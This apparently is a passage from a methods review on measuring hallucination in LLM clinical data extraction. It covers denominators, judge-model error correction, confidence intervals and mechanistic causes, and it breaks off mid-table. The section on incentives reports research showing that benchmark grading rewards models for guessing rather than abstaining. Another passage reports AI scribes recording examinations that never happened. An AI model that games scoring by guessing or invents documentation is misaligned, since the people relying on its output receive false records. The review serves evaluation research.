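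More annotators will not help if the coding rule is unclear. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports that about a third of the audited labels for the data-sharing criterion needed correction even after double extraction, mostly because people disagreed about what counted as data sharing.

Raw agreement between annotators can hide such problems when errors are rare. Two people who each flagged 5% of values at random would still agree on 90.5% of them, because both would leave most values unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

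kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When another clinician relabelled ten of the notes in Gupta and colleagues' study, the two reviewers agreed on whether each note contained a hallucination, but kappa for individual sentences was only 0.41. For omissions, it was 0.61. Schwethelm and colleagues instead report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and tends to stay high when nearly all items are correct. Their values ranged from 0.88 to almost 1 but are not comparable with kappa.

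A gold standard can also favour one of the models under test. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, review a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 extracted cognitive test scores from medical records. GPT-4 hallucinated 3 scores and LLaMA-2 hallucinated 27, but the gold standard was GPT-4's output after human correction. Any plausible GPT-4 error that a reviewer missed would therefore count as correct. The true gap may still be large, but its size can't be determined from this design.

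It is safer for annotators to record their values before they see any model output. The adjudicator should then see each disputed pair of values without knowing which came from the model. Someone should also recheck a random sample of the cells where the model and the annotators agree, since both can make the same mistake.

### One output, several hallucination rates

Suppose a team extracts 20 fields from each of 50 notes, which gives 1,000 cells. The gold standard has a value in 300 cells and leaves 700 empty. The model fills 320 cells, with these results:

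| Model's output | Gold standard has a value | Gold standard is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | 270 | 0 |
| Wrong value | 15 | 35 |
| No value | 15 | 665 |

The team could publish any of the following rates.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values in cells that should be empty, as a share of all cells | 35 / 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Share of empty cells that the model filled | 35 / 700 | 5.0% |
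| Share of emitted values that belong in no cell | 35 / 320 | 10.9% |
| Share of emitted values that are wrong for any reason | (35 + 15) / 320 | 15.6% |
| Values in cells that should be empty, per note | 35 / 50 | 0.7 |

The rate for all cells is easy to lower without reducing the number of inventions. If the team added 20 fields that none of the notes mention, and the model left them all empty, this rate would fall from 3.5% to 1.75%, and the rate for empty cells would fall from 5% to 2.1%. The rate for emitted values would stay at 10.9%, because the same 35 inventions would still be among the same 320 values.

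The rate among emitted values, by contrast, changes with the notes. At a hospital whose doctors write more, 600 of the 1,000 cells might have a gold value. A model that still filled 5% of the empty cells and gave a value for 95% of the rest would produce 20 invented values among 590 emitted, or 3.4%. The model would be no better than before, but it would have fewer empty cells to fill.

The rate for empty cells is the most useful for comparing models, provided that the models see the same notes and fields. A researcher who receives the finished table needs to know what share of its values, 10.9% or 15.6%, to distrust. The higher figure equals one minus precision. It is an upper limit on unsupported values, because some of the 15 wrong values may be clipped phrases or rounding errors. If the paper prints the six counts in the first table, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

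These rates also depend on the accuracy of the gold standard. If 10 of the 35 values counted as inventions were in the notes but missed by the annotators, the rate for empty cells would be 25/690, or 3.6%.

Some benchmarks account for empty cells in precision and recall. Two 2026 benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, handle them differently. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a value where the gold standard is empty as a hallucination and a missing value as an omission. The July *ExtractBench* (2026) includes every single-value field in both denominators and gives credit for each correctly empty one. Under the July rule, the example's precision and recall are both 93.5%, compared with 84.4% and 90%, respectively, under the usual formulas. This rule rewards correct abstention, which ordinary F1 does not, but a schema with many rarely used fields will raise both scores.

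### How studies choose their denominators

Many studies report no hallucination rate. Adiniaev and colleagues found one in only 2 of the 11 studies in their review. Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026) do report a rate, and they state its formula unusually clearly in *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*. They used GPT-4o to extract 38 attributes of environmental and wearable sensors, such as manufacturer and battery type, from 20 research papers. This task has the same form as extraction from clinical notes. They counted a hallucination whenever GPT-4o gave a value for an attribute marked "N/A" in the experts' reference, then divided each sensor's count by 38. They mention the number of "N/A" attributes as an alternative denominator, but preferred one that was the same for every sensor.

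The median rate was 2.63%, or one attribute in 38, and the mean was 3.54%. The published counts can be roughly converted to the other denominators. The 29 sensors with a rate had 39 hallucinated values in total. An average sensor had about 8 reported attributes and 30 empty ones, so GPT-4o filled in about 4.5% of the empty attributes. If it also found nearly all the reported ones, about one in seven of the values it produced was hallucinated.

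The hallucination rate leaves out 7 of the 36 sensors because GPT-4o missed them entirely. In a few cases, the experts accepted the model's inference and changed the reference to match, which removed potential hallucinations from the count. The results table is also inconsistent under the team's definitions. For four sensors from one paper, it lists an accuracy of 0.97, or one error in 38 attributes, but a hallucination rate of 10.53%, or four hallucinations in 38.

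Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, used claims instead of fields as the denominator. Nurses in a Taiwanese hospital dictated their observations, speech-recognition software transcribed them, and GPT-4o sorted the text into four fields. The F1 of 0.82 measures only whether the right fields had something in them, so an invented dose would not lower it if that field was supposed to be filled. To check the content, the team used RAGAS, a software library that has a judge model split the output into short factual claims and look for support for each one in a reference text.

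On average, 2.51% of the claims in a record were unsupported, and 26 of the 327 records (7.95%) contained at least one unsupported claim. Together, these figures imply that about a third of the claims in an affected record were unsupported on average, so the errors were concentrated in a few records. Neither figure alone shows this. A nurse who has to check records would want to know the percentage of records affected.

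The reference text was a human transcript of the recording, so the rate also includes the speech recogniser's errors. The mean rose to 8.98% with a recogniser that the team had not adapted to nursing speech, even though GPT-4o's task was the same. GPT-4o was also the judge, and no nurse checked its verdicts quantitatively. The rate's unit is uncertain because the methods section describes a share of claims, while a table note describes a share of tokens.

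Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, inferred the risk of hallucination from precision and did not measure hallucination itself. They extracted tumour size and three receptor results from 532 breast-cancer pathology reports. For one receptor, HER2, GPT-4o mini's precision was between 56.40% and 59.57%, and the team suggest that the model may be at elevated risk of false-positive extractions.

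Low precision is weak evidence of invention here because each receptor result could be positive, negative, equivocal or not reported, and a model that labels a negative result "positive" lowers its precision without inventing a test. The relevant measure is how often the model gave a result for a report that had none. The team could have read this number from the confusion matrices they had already built, which count every combination of true and predicted category. They also recorded failed extractions as "not reported", which is scored as an error when the report contains a result but as correct when it does not. Counting unreadable outputs separately, as a parseability rate, avoids that false credit. The paper does not report how many people annotated the reports or how well they agreed.

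Other studies use different denominators. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) measures hallucination on the empty fields of handwritten forms. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left 93% of these fields empty and hallucinated in 7%. Das and colleagues describe the seven hallucinated attributes in their 40 cancer reports as fewer than one per five patients, which sounds much more frequent than the equivalent 0.2% of attributes.

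Studies also differ in the numerator, which is the number of outputs they count as hallucinations. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* counts any value given where the ground truth has none (13 in 1,063). *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* counts an extra record only if reviewers can find no reason for it in the document. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* has the narrowest definition, counting only answers that do not exist in the context of the task, such as a made-up term in the style of the official vocabulary. Wrongly assigning a real term to a paper would not count as a hallucination under that definition. The same output could therefore have a high hallucination rate in one of these studies and a rate of zero in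 another.

### Open lists and partial matches

Some extraction tasks, such as listing every past illness in a note, have no fixed set of cells to fill, so nobody can count the true negatives, the illnesses a model correctly left out. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy as true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For open lists like these, a hallucination rate must be calculated per returned value, per note or per patient.

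Lists also need a rule for partial matches. In their review of clinical extraction, Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they used strict or lenient matching (which Hu and colleagues call exact and relaxed) and whether they scored each span of text or the document as a whole.

Suppose a note contains ten entities. Model A finds them all but shortens "dry macular degeneration" to "macular degeneration". Model B copies all ten correctly and adds a drug that the patient never took.

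| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clipped phrase | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model B, invented drug | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If model A drops a word from an extracted phrase, model B adds a drug that isn't in the note, and their outputs are otherwise correct, strict F1 ranks model B higher. The shortened phrase counts as both a false positive and a missed entity, whereas the invented drug counts only as a false positive.

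Lenient matching corrects the ranking in this case but can miss serious errors. "Wet macular degeneration" shares two of its three words with "dry macular degeneration", so a program that compares words might treat them as a match. Grouping numbers into broad categories can also hide errors. Jain and colleagues scored tumour sizes in three bands, under 2 cm, 2 to 5 cm and over 5 cm, so an invented 3 cm would count as correct if the real size was 4 cm.

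A boundary error can also be clinically important. In one of Schwethelm and colleagues' examples, the model selected a passage of test results that ended two lines too early, leaving out a suspected bowel obstruction. Reporting both strict and lenient scores, with a count of each kind of error, is therefore better than relying on either score alone.

Across 13,744 judged items, Schwethelm and colleagues found 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes, 42 changes of clinical meaning, 14 fabrications and 10 boundary errors. Fabrications alone made up 0.1% of items. But some other errors also lack support in the note. In one of the wrong attributes, the model recorded a single dose of the diuretic furosemide as a daily dose, which no passage in the note supports. If wrong attributes and changed meanings also count as unsupported values, the rate is about 1.5%.

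### Judge models as measuring instruments

Checking thousands of extracted values by hand takes a long time, so many researchers use a judge model to count the unsupported ones. Judge models can also verify values during extraction, but measuring a rate is a different task, in which some mistakes are acceptable as long as researchers know how often the judge makes them.

Teams that use a language model to judge extracted values can check its reliability by having clinicians label a sample of the same values. Agreement depends on what the judge is assessing. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that scored summaries of patient records on nine aspects of quality, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six open-weight judges with radiologists on detecting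 hallucinations. Agreement scores ranged from only 0.37 to 0.55, and the judges missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which extracts timelines from mental-health records, left the search for unsupported claims entirely to human annotators for this reason.

A judge may also make mostly one kind of mistake. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge decided whether a text gave the patient a particular diagnosis. A human reviewer found that 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, but found no false negatives. In 15 of those 19, the judge had cited only symptoms. Such a judge would be a poor choice for the strict coding rule, because it would accept a diagnosis that the model had inferred but the doctor had never made.

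Researchers can also test a judge by planting errors in notes and checking whether it finds them. Gupta and colleagues added an invented normal examination finding to each of 40 notes. Their judge, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 40. ROUGE-1, a score based on shared words, fell by only 0.016 on average, so word overlap is nearly useless for detecting these errors. But a version of the same check found none of the planted findings when it ran on GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-Next-80B. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

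Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. The judges that Gupta and colleagues built to detect text in the wrong section did well on most planted examples, but on real complaints from clinicians their precision was 0.24 and their recall 0.13.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once a team knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the count. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported values that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported values that it passes. The judge's flags come from both groups:

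flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same expression. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have long used it to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests.

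Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of values. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The correction is large because most of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge is right about most values. Among 1,000 values, about 35 are unsupported, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 965 supported values, which adds 48 flags, for a total of 80. If the judge had flagged only 4% of values, the formula would give a negative rate. This can happen by chance, and Lee and colleagues then report zero.

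The corrected rate carries extra uncertainty because the team estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the judge checked 1,000 values and the team measured its accuracy on 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones, the 95% interval around the 3.5% runs from 0% to about 8%. Raising the supported sample to 1,000 narrows the interval to about 1% to 6%. When hallucinations are rare, most of the labelled values should be supported ones, because a small error in specificity produces many false alarms.

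Comparing two extraction models is riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reusing the figures for another's. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 3.5%, but its writing style lowers the judge's specificity to 0.92. The judge will flag about 10.9% of its values. Correcting with the old specificity of 0.95 gives a rate of 6.9%, so the second model's rate appears to be about twice the first's.

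A judge's accuracy can depend on which model's output it is judging. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for another, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. In one comparison, using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. A team that compares extraction models should therefore have people label some output from each.

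Another method, PPI++, starts from the error rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's flagged rate differs between that sample and the full test set. Fiedler found it more stable when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues warn that it can be biased if the two sets contain different kinds of cases. Neither method corrects errors in the human labels, since both treat those labels as correct. In Gupta and colleagues' study, many of the judge's flags looked like false alarms when compared with the clinicians' first labels, but the adjudicator later accepted them as real hallucinations.

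### Confidence limits for rare errors

Many hallucination rates are based on only a few errors. *Dementia-R1* reports three fabricated scores in 600 notes, a rate of 0.5% with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%. Another audit of the same size could easily find one fabrication or six. The rate would also be higher among notes that name a score without giving its value, but calculating it requires the number of such notes.

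Finding no errors does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *r* and the cells are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cells is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of *n* cells finds no errors, the true error rate is probably at most about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No errors in 300 cells means that the true rate is probably at most about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 cells without an error. When the team measures how often a model fills cells that should be empty, only those cells count towards *n*. If 700 of 1,000 test cells have a gold value, the team has only 300 chances to find an invented one.

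Cells from the same note are rarely independent. A badly scanned page or an unusual layout can cause several errors at once, as the concentration of errors in a few nursing records suggests. Treating the cells as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Schwethelm and colleagues accounted for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 171 cases at random from their 171, allowing repeats, recalculated the accuracy, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Because all cells from a case were sampled together, the interval reflected errors that occur together.

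When a judge counts the hallucinations, the bootstrap can also include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which is about scientific peer review, redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time it resamples the papers, and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula.

A bootstrap fails when the sample contains no errors, because every resample will also contain none and the interval will run from zero to zero. The rule of three still works, but the team should count notes rather than cells if the cells within a note are related. Schwethelm and colleagues found no fabrications in 3,715 judged items from physical examinations. If those items were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.08% of items. But they came from only 171 cases, so it is safer to say that at most about 1.7% of cases contain a fabrication that the doctors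 would have noticed.

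## Where unsupported values come from

A hallucination rate measures how often a model adds unsupported values, but a team needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. For example, better training may stop a model from guessing, but it cannot determine which of two contradictory measurements in a note is right. Most research on the causes inside models uses general text, such as questions about capital cities. The clinical studies record which fields models get wrong, but their explanations for these errors are mostly untested.

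### How a model fills an empty field

An eye-clinic note records a visual acuity of 20/40 for the right eye but doesn't record one for the left. A decoder-only model calculates next-token probabilities the same way whether or not the note contains an answer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, describe this calculation. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, such as the "20/40" in the note. A feed-forward network adds associations that the model learned in training and stores in its weights, for instance that 20/20 and 20/30 are common acuities. Both contributions go into the same vector. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary,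 and the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^score / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

Suppose that only three continuations were possible and that each was a single token. The scores in this table are invented.

| Continuation | Right eye | Left eye | Left eye, told to write `null` if no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/40 | 6 (98%) | 1 (21%) | 1 (9%) |
| 20/30 | 2 (2%) | 2 (58%) | 2 (24%) |
| `null` | 1 (1%) | 1 (21%) | 3 (67%) |

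For the right eye, copying from the note adds 5 points to 20/40, which makes it almost certain. For the left eye, the model has nothing to copy, so its stored associations make 20/30 the most probable answer. The instruction adds 2 points to `null`. Software that always takes the most probable token would then leave the field empty, but software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would still invent an acuity about one time in three.

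If the output format does not allow an empty value, the model has to invent one when the note lacks the information. One of the prompts in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of discharge summaries, discourages this by offering the value "not_documented" and stating that most patients have many fields with no relevant text.

Commercial products also fill in what a note usually contains, even when the consultation doesn't support it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an audit of three AI scribes, programs that write a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Two of them documented a physical examination after telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. They had rewritten the patient's own account as examination findings, so the details came from the conversation but the claim that a doctor had examined the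 patient was unsupported.

### Attention heads that copy from the text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that copy text from the input. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that could be answered only from that sentence. They counted a head as copying a token if the model wrote a token from the needle while the head attended most to that same token in the needle. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle would have a retrieval score of 0.9. After about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads.

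They then switched off the model's retrieval heads. One needle was that the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Without its retrieval heads, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer that was not in the text. Switching off the same number of other heads did much less damage. Losing the retrieval heads lowered F1 by as much as 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, but made little difference on exam questions that the model answered directly from memory.

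The intact models sometimes failed too. When a model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but focused on that passage. When it made up a sentence, they mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. Recording the right eye's 20/40 for the left eye would be a copying error of the first kind, while a 20/30 that appears nowhere in the note would be made up.

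These experiments explain how a model can miss a value that is in the text. They are weaker evidence about empty fields, because the text always contained the needle. Attention may well drift to the first token when the text has no answer, but showing that would need a test without a needle. Wu and colleagues used no clinical text, and their models are now old, but *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) also identifies retrieval heads in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. *DeCoRe* (2024) gives an example of a hallucination that appeared when ten of these heads were switched off in Llama 3 8B.

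The most closely related clinical work uses attention as a warning signal. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) scores each sentence of a clinical summary by how strongly its tokens attend to the source. Piya and Beheshti calculate a similar score but add a separate check of the content, because a model can attend to the note and still write something the note does not support. For example, if a model copied the right eye's acuity as the left eye's, the value would probably get a good attention score.

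### When the text and stored knowledge disagree

Jin and colleagues tested what happens when a model's memory conflicts with the text it is given. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J false statements, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, they found "memory heads" that favoured Paris and "context heads" that favoured Rome. Across eight models, the answer came from memory 49.7% of the time on average. Switching off selected context heads raised this to 93.7%, while switching off memory heads raised the use of the supplied text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

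Switching off the memory heads may not prevent unsupported values in extraction, because the same head can have opposite effects on different prompts. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma 2B with one-sentence false statements and with whole paragraphs that argued for the false answer. Switching off one particular head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 in the one-sentence version and lowered it by 0.17 in the paragraph version. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

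Switching off more heads did not reliably help either. In the paragraph version, the probability of the true answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 when Li and colleagues switched off the three most helpful heads, but only to 0.14 when they switched off ten. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also found that results vary a good deal with how the conflict is phrased. All three studies used open-weight models and general facts, so none shows how much a current commercial model relies on a clinical note.

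Medical experiments suggest that models usually follow the supplied text over their own knowledge. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, and supplied reports of the relevant clinical trials. When the real treatment was replaced with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance, the models mostly gave the same answers. Even when the prompt asked for scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. In *HealthContradict* (2025), an incorrect passage lowered the accuracy of Meditron3-8B, a medical model, by 21.6 points on health questions.

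This is dangerous in a medical adviser, but it is mostly what a researcher wants from extraction. If a doctor has recorded an unusual dose, the table should contain that dose. The risk is greater when the note doesn't contain the value. Mo and colleagues also asked their questions without the trial reports, and the models answered "uncertain" more often. They did so less often in free text than in a multiple-choice format that listed "uncertain" as an option, and for some toxic substances they gave a definite answer with a plausible explanation. These results are only loosely comparable to extraction with a missing value, because the questions were about medical facts rather than the contents of a document.

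### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training produces errors even if every training document is correct. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, and prove that a model which is poor at judging must also make errors when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration

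Miscalibration here measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies, and it is usually small after pretraining. The ratio of valid to wrong answers is also small for a fact such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

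Like a birthday, a patient's acuity can't be learned from other patients' notes, however many there are. The proof therefore helps explain why a model can produce a range of plausible acuities, but not why it would write one of them when it could write `null`.

Kalai and colleagues explain this by looking at the later stages of training and the tests that developers want their models to pass. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit.

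"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is right with probability *p* therefore averages *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points when it answers, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9.

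The argument applies only partly to extraction. On a form, `null` means the note gives no value, and a fair test counts a correct `null` as right, so a guess in an empty field loses a point. The incentive to guess returns when a test contains few empty fields. If 95% of the fields have a value, a model that never writes `null` can still reach 95% accuracy. Measuring only recall rewards guessing even more. Models that learn to guess on exam questions may also guess on forms, but the paper has no experiment on clinical notes to show this.

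*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. It also offers training on human ratings as an explanation for hallucination, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to all others. For extraction, the practical problem is how many real values a team must give up to avoid invented ones.

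### Vessel and side in stroke reports

A mechanical thrombectomy removes a clot from an artery in the brain through a catheter. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 German reports of this procedure from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They trained seven small models on 1,900 of the reports to write the summarising "impression" from the detailed findings, then tested them on the other 100. Two radiologists checked the four best models and found hallucinations in 23% to 25% of each model's summaries.

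Of the 100 errors the table lists by type, 51 involve the wrong side of the body and 35 the wrong vessel. The paper gives these as 44.7% and 30.7% of the hallucinations, which understates both because the percentages are based on a total of 114 that appears to count summaries with two errors more than once.

Eminovic and colleagues suggest that models combine sides, vessels and segments wrongly because reports repeat the words for sides and vessels so often and name so many vessel segments. This fits what Wu and colleagues saw when retrieval heads focused on the wrong passage, but nobody examined the internals of these models to check. Other errors did not come from combining terms in the findings, such as when Mistral 7B named an artery and a segment that the findings never mentioned. Some of the original impressions in the training data were incomplete, which may also have contributed.

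The number of hallucinations counted depends heavily on how they are defined, as the errors in catheter pass counts show. The findings did not always state the number of passes. Gemma 2 9B gave a number in 56 summaries, and only 23 were completely correct, while Mistral gave one in 38 and was right in 29. Across the four models, 82 of 176 pass counts were not completely correct, yet the list of hallucinations includes only five pass counts. Some of the 82 were only partly wrong, but a strict coding rule would probably classify many more than five as unsupported.

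In another case, the patient had a small bleed during the procedure, but all four models wrote that there had been no complications, which is probably the usual sentence in such summaries. The findings in this case did mention the bleed, so a model can fall back on the usual wording even when the text contradicts it. However, the task was to write a summary, and a form with a separate field for complications might have produced fewer such errors.

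### Missing scores in dementia notes

*Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores* (Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, 2024) tested extraction directly, with models that are now old. The models had to find results of the MMSE, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, and the CDR, a rating of dementia severity. GPT-4 invented 3 scores and LLaMA-2 invented 27, measured against a gold standard made by correcting GPT-4's output.

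The abstract gives "true-negative rates" for the MMSE of 96% for GPT-4 and 60% for LLaMA-2. These are the share of each model's empty answers that were correct, rather than, as the name suggests, the share of notes without a score that the model correctly left empty. The two figures also come from different sets of notes. GPT-4's 96% is 24 of 25 empty answers in the notes that two people reviewed, while LLaMA-2's 60% is 66 of 110 empty answers in all 710 notes. The paper's counts for the full set also give the rate at which each model filled a field that should have been empty.

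| All notes | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty MMSE answers that were right | 76 of 77 (99%) | 66 of 110 (60%) |
| Notes without an MMSE score that the model filled | 39 of 115 (34%) | 49 of 115 (43%) |
| Notes without a CDR score that the model filled | 76 of 608 (13%) | 119 of 608 (20%) |

GPT-4 was therefore almost always right when it left the MMSE field empty, but it filled the field in a third of the notes that had no score. The gap between the models in this rate is much smaller than the abstract suggests. Both rates may be higher than in ordinary notes, because Zhang and colleagues selected notes that mentioned at least one of the two tests.

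Many of these values were real numbers that the models attached to the wrong item. In the notes with two reviewers, GPT-4 made 39 errors on the MMSE: 17 scores from a different test, 19 wrong dates and the 3 invented scores. LLaMA-2 reported another test's score 19 times, so the two models were about equally prone to this mistake. They differed mainly in how many scores they invented and how many they missed. LLaMA-2 missed 25, some of them perhaps because the software gave it only the first 3,696 tokens of each note and its instructions.

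### Trial details in papers that are not trials

*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* covers 117 publications about extracting data from research papers and excludes work on health records. The models that invented trial details were trained on reports that nearly always include a number of participants and a comparison group. Training examples with empty fields might reduce this, but specialised training is not the only cause, since models given only a written instruction also made up participant numbers.

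The review links hallucinations to numbers, complicated descriptions, and information that is missing or only implied. For example, a trial report may give the size of each group but not the total, so a model that reports a total must add them up. If some participants dropped out, the sum may be wrong. In one reviewed study, human annotators also inferred missing information, which made the gold standard less consistent and could teach a model to do the same.

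### Causes in the note

Some wrong values are already in the note, so even a model that copied perfectly would reproduce them. Suppose the eye-clinic note gave the right eye's acuity as 20/40 in the examination and 20/60 in the summary. Either value would be grounded, and the model would have no basis for choosing the right one. If the doctor had pasted the 20/40 from last year's visit, a model that extracted it would match the note but give the wrong acuity for the patient. Under the strict coding rule, neither case is a hallucination, although a wrong value in either would look like a model error to someone who compared the table with a fresh measurement.

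Templates and abbreviations can lead a model to add unsupported values. An electronic form may print "Left eye:" with nothing after it, the kind of near miss that produced the fabricated scores in *Dementia-R1*. "CDR" is a dementia rating in a memory clinic but the cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the optic nerve, in an eye clinic. When the note does not spell out the term, the model has to interpret it from the surrounding text and associations it learned in training. Llama 2 misinterpreted IVFA, expanding it into a procedure that does not exist.

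Software that processes a note before it reaches the model can also cause problems. Zhang and colleagues removed the notes' formatting before giving them to the models, while the human reviewers saw the original layout. If a table's layout shows which score belongs to which test, removing that layout can make a clear note ambiguous.

A team can investigate a wrong value by editing the note and running the model again, much as Jin and colleagues changed the stated capital of France. If the team changes the right eye's acuity from 20/40 to 20/400 and the output changes too, the model is using that passage. If the team deletes the acuity and the model still writes 20/40, the value must come from elsewhere in the note or from the model's weights. The team should run each version several times with the same settings, so that random sampling is not mistaken for an effect of the edit.

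An extracted value can depend on the note's text and still be unsupported. If a note mentioned AREDS vitamins but no eye disease, a model might record macular degeneration, a diagnosis the doctor never made. That diagnosis would disappear from the output if the team deleted the vitamins from the note. The *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol explicitly forbids inferring a diagnosis from medication alone.

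## Choosing and training the model

A team whose model keeps adding unsupported values can choose a different model or train the one it has. The three main options are an encoder tagger, a decoder prompted with written instructions, and a decoder fine-tuned on labelled notes. Researchers have compared these options many times since 2025, but nearly always by F1, which combines invented, mislabelled and missed values in one score.

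### What each option needs

An encoder tagger protects best against fabricated text because it can only label words already in the note. But the team must label many notes to train it, and may have to label more when the tagger moves to another hospital. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, trained four encoders on public datasets and tested them on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The encoders' F1 for finding medical concepts was at least 15% lower there than on the public test notes. Training on local notes raised it by 7.5% to 15%.

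A prompted decoder needs no training notes, although the team still needs labelled notes to test it. Hasheminasab and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it, and it scored higher on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones. A decoder can also infer values that are not stated in the note, such as a calendar date from "yesterday morning".

Fine-tuning a decoder takes labelled notes, a GPU and someone who knows how to train a model. The model learns the team's fields and format from those notes.

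### Comparisons by F1

Hu and colleagues trained BERT and several Llama models on the same 1,413 notes and tested them on 175 others. The table gives F1 for exact matches, first for entities and then for relations. The last row is the average time per test note, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Source of test notes (training notes from that source) | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
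| Outpatient clinics (1,292) | 0.921 / 0.898 | 0.929 / 0.936 | 0.932 / 0.937 |
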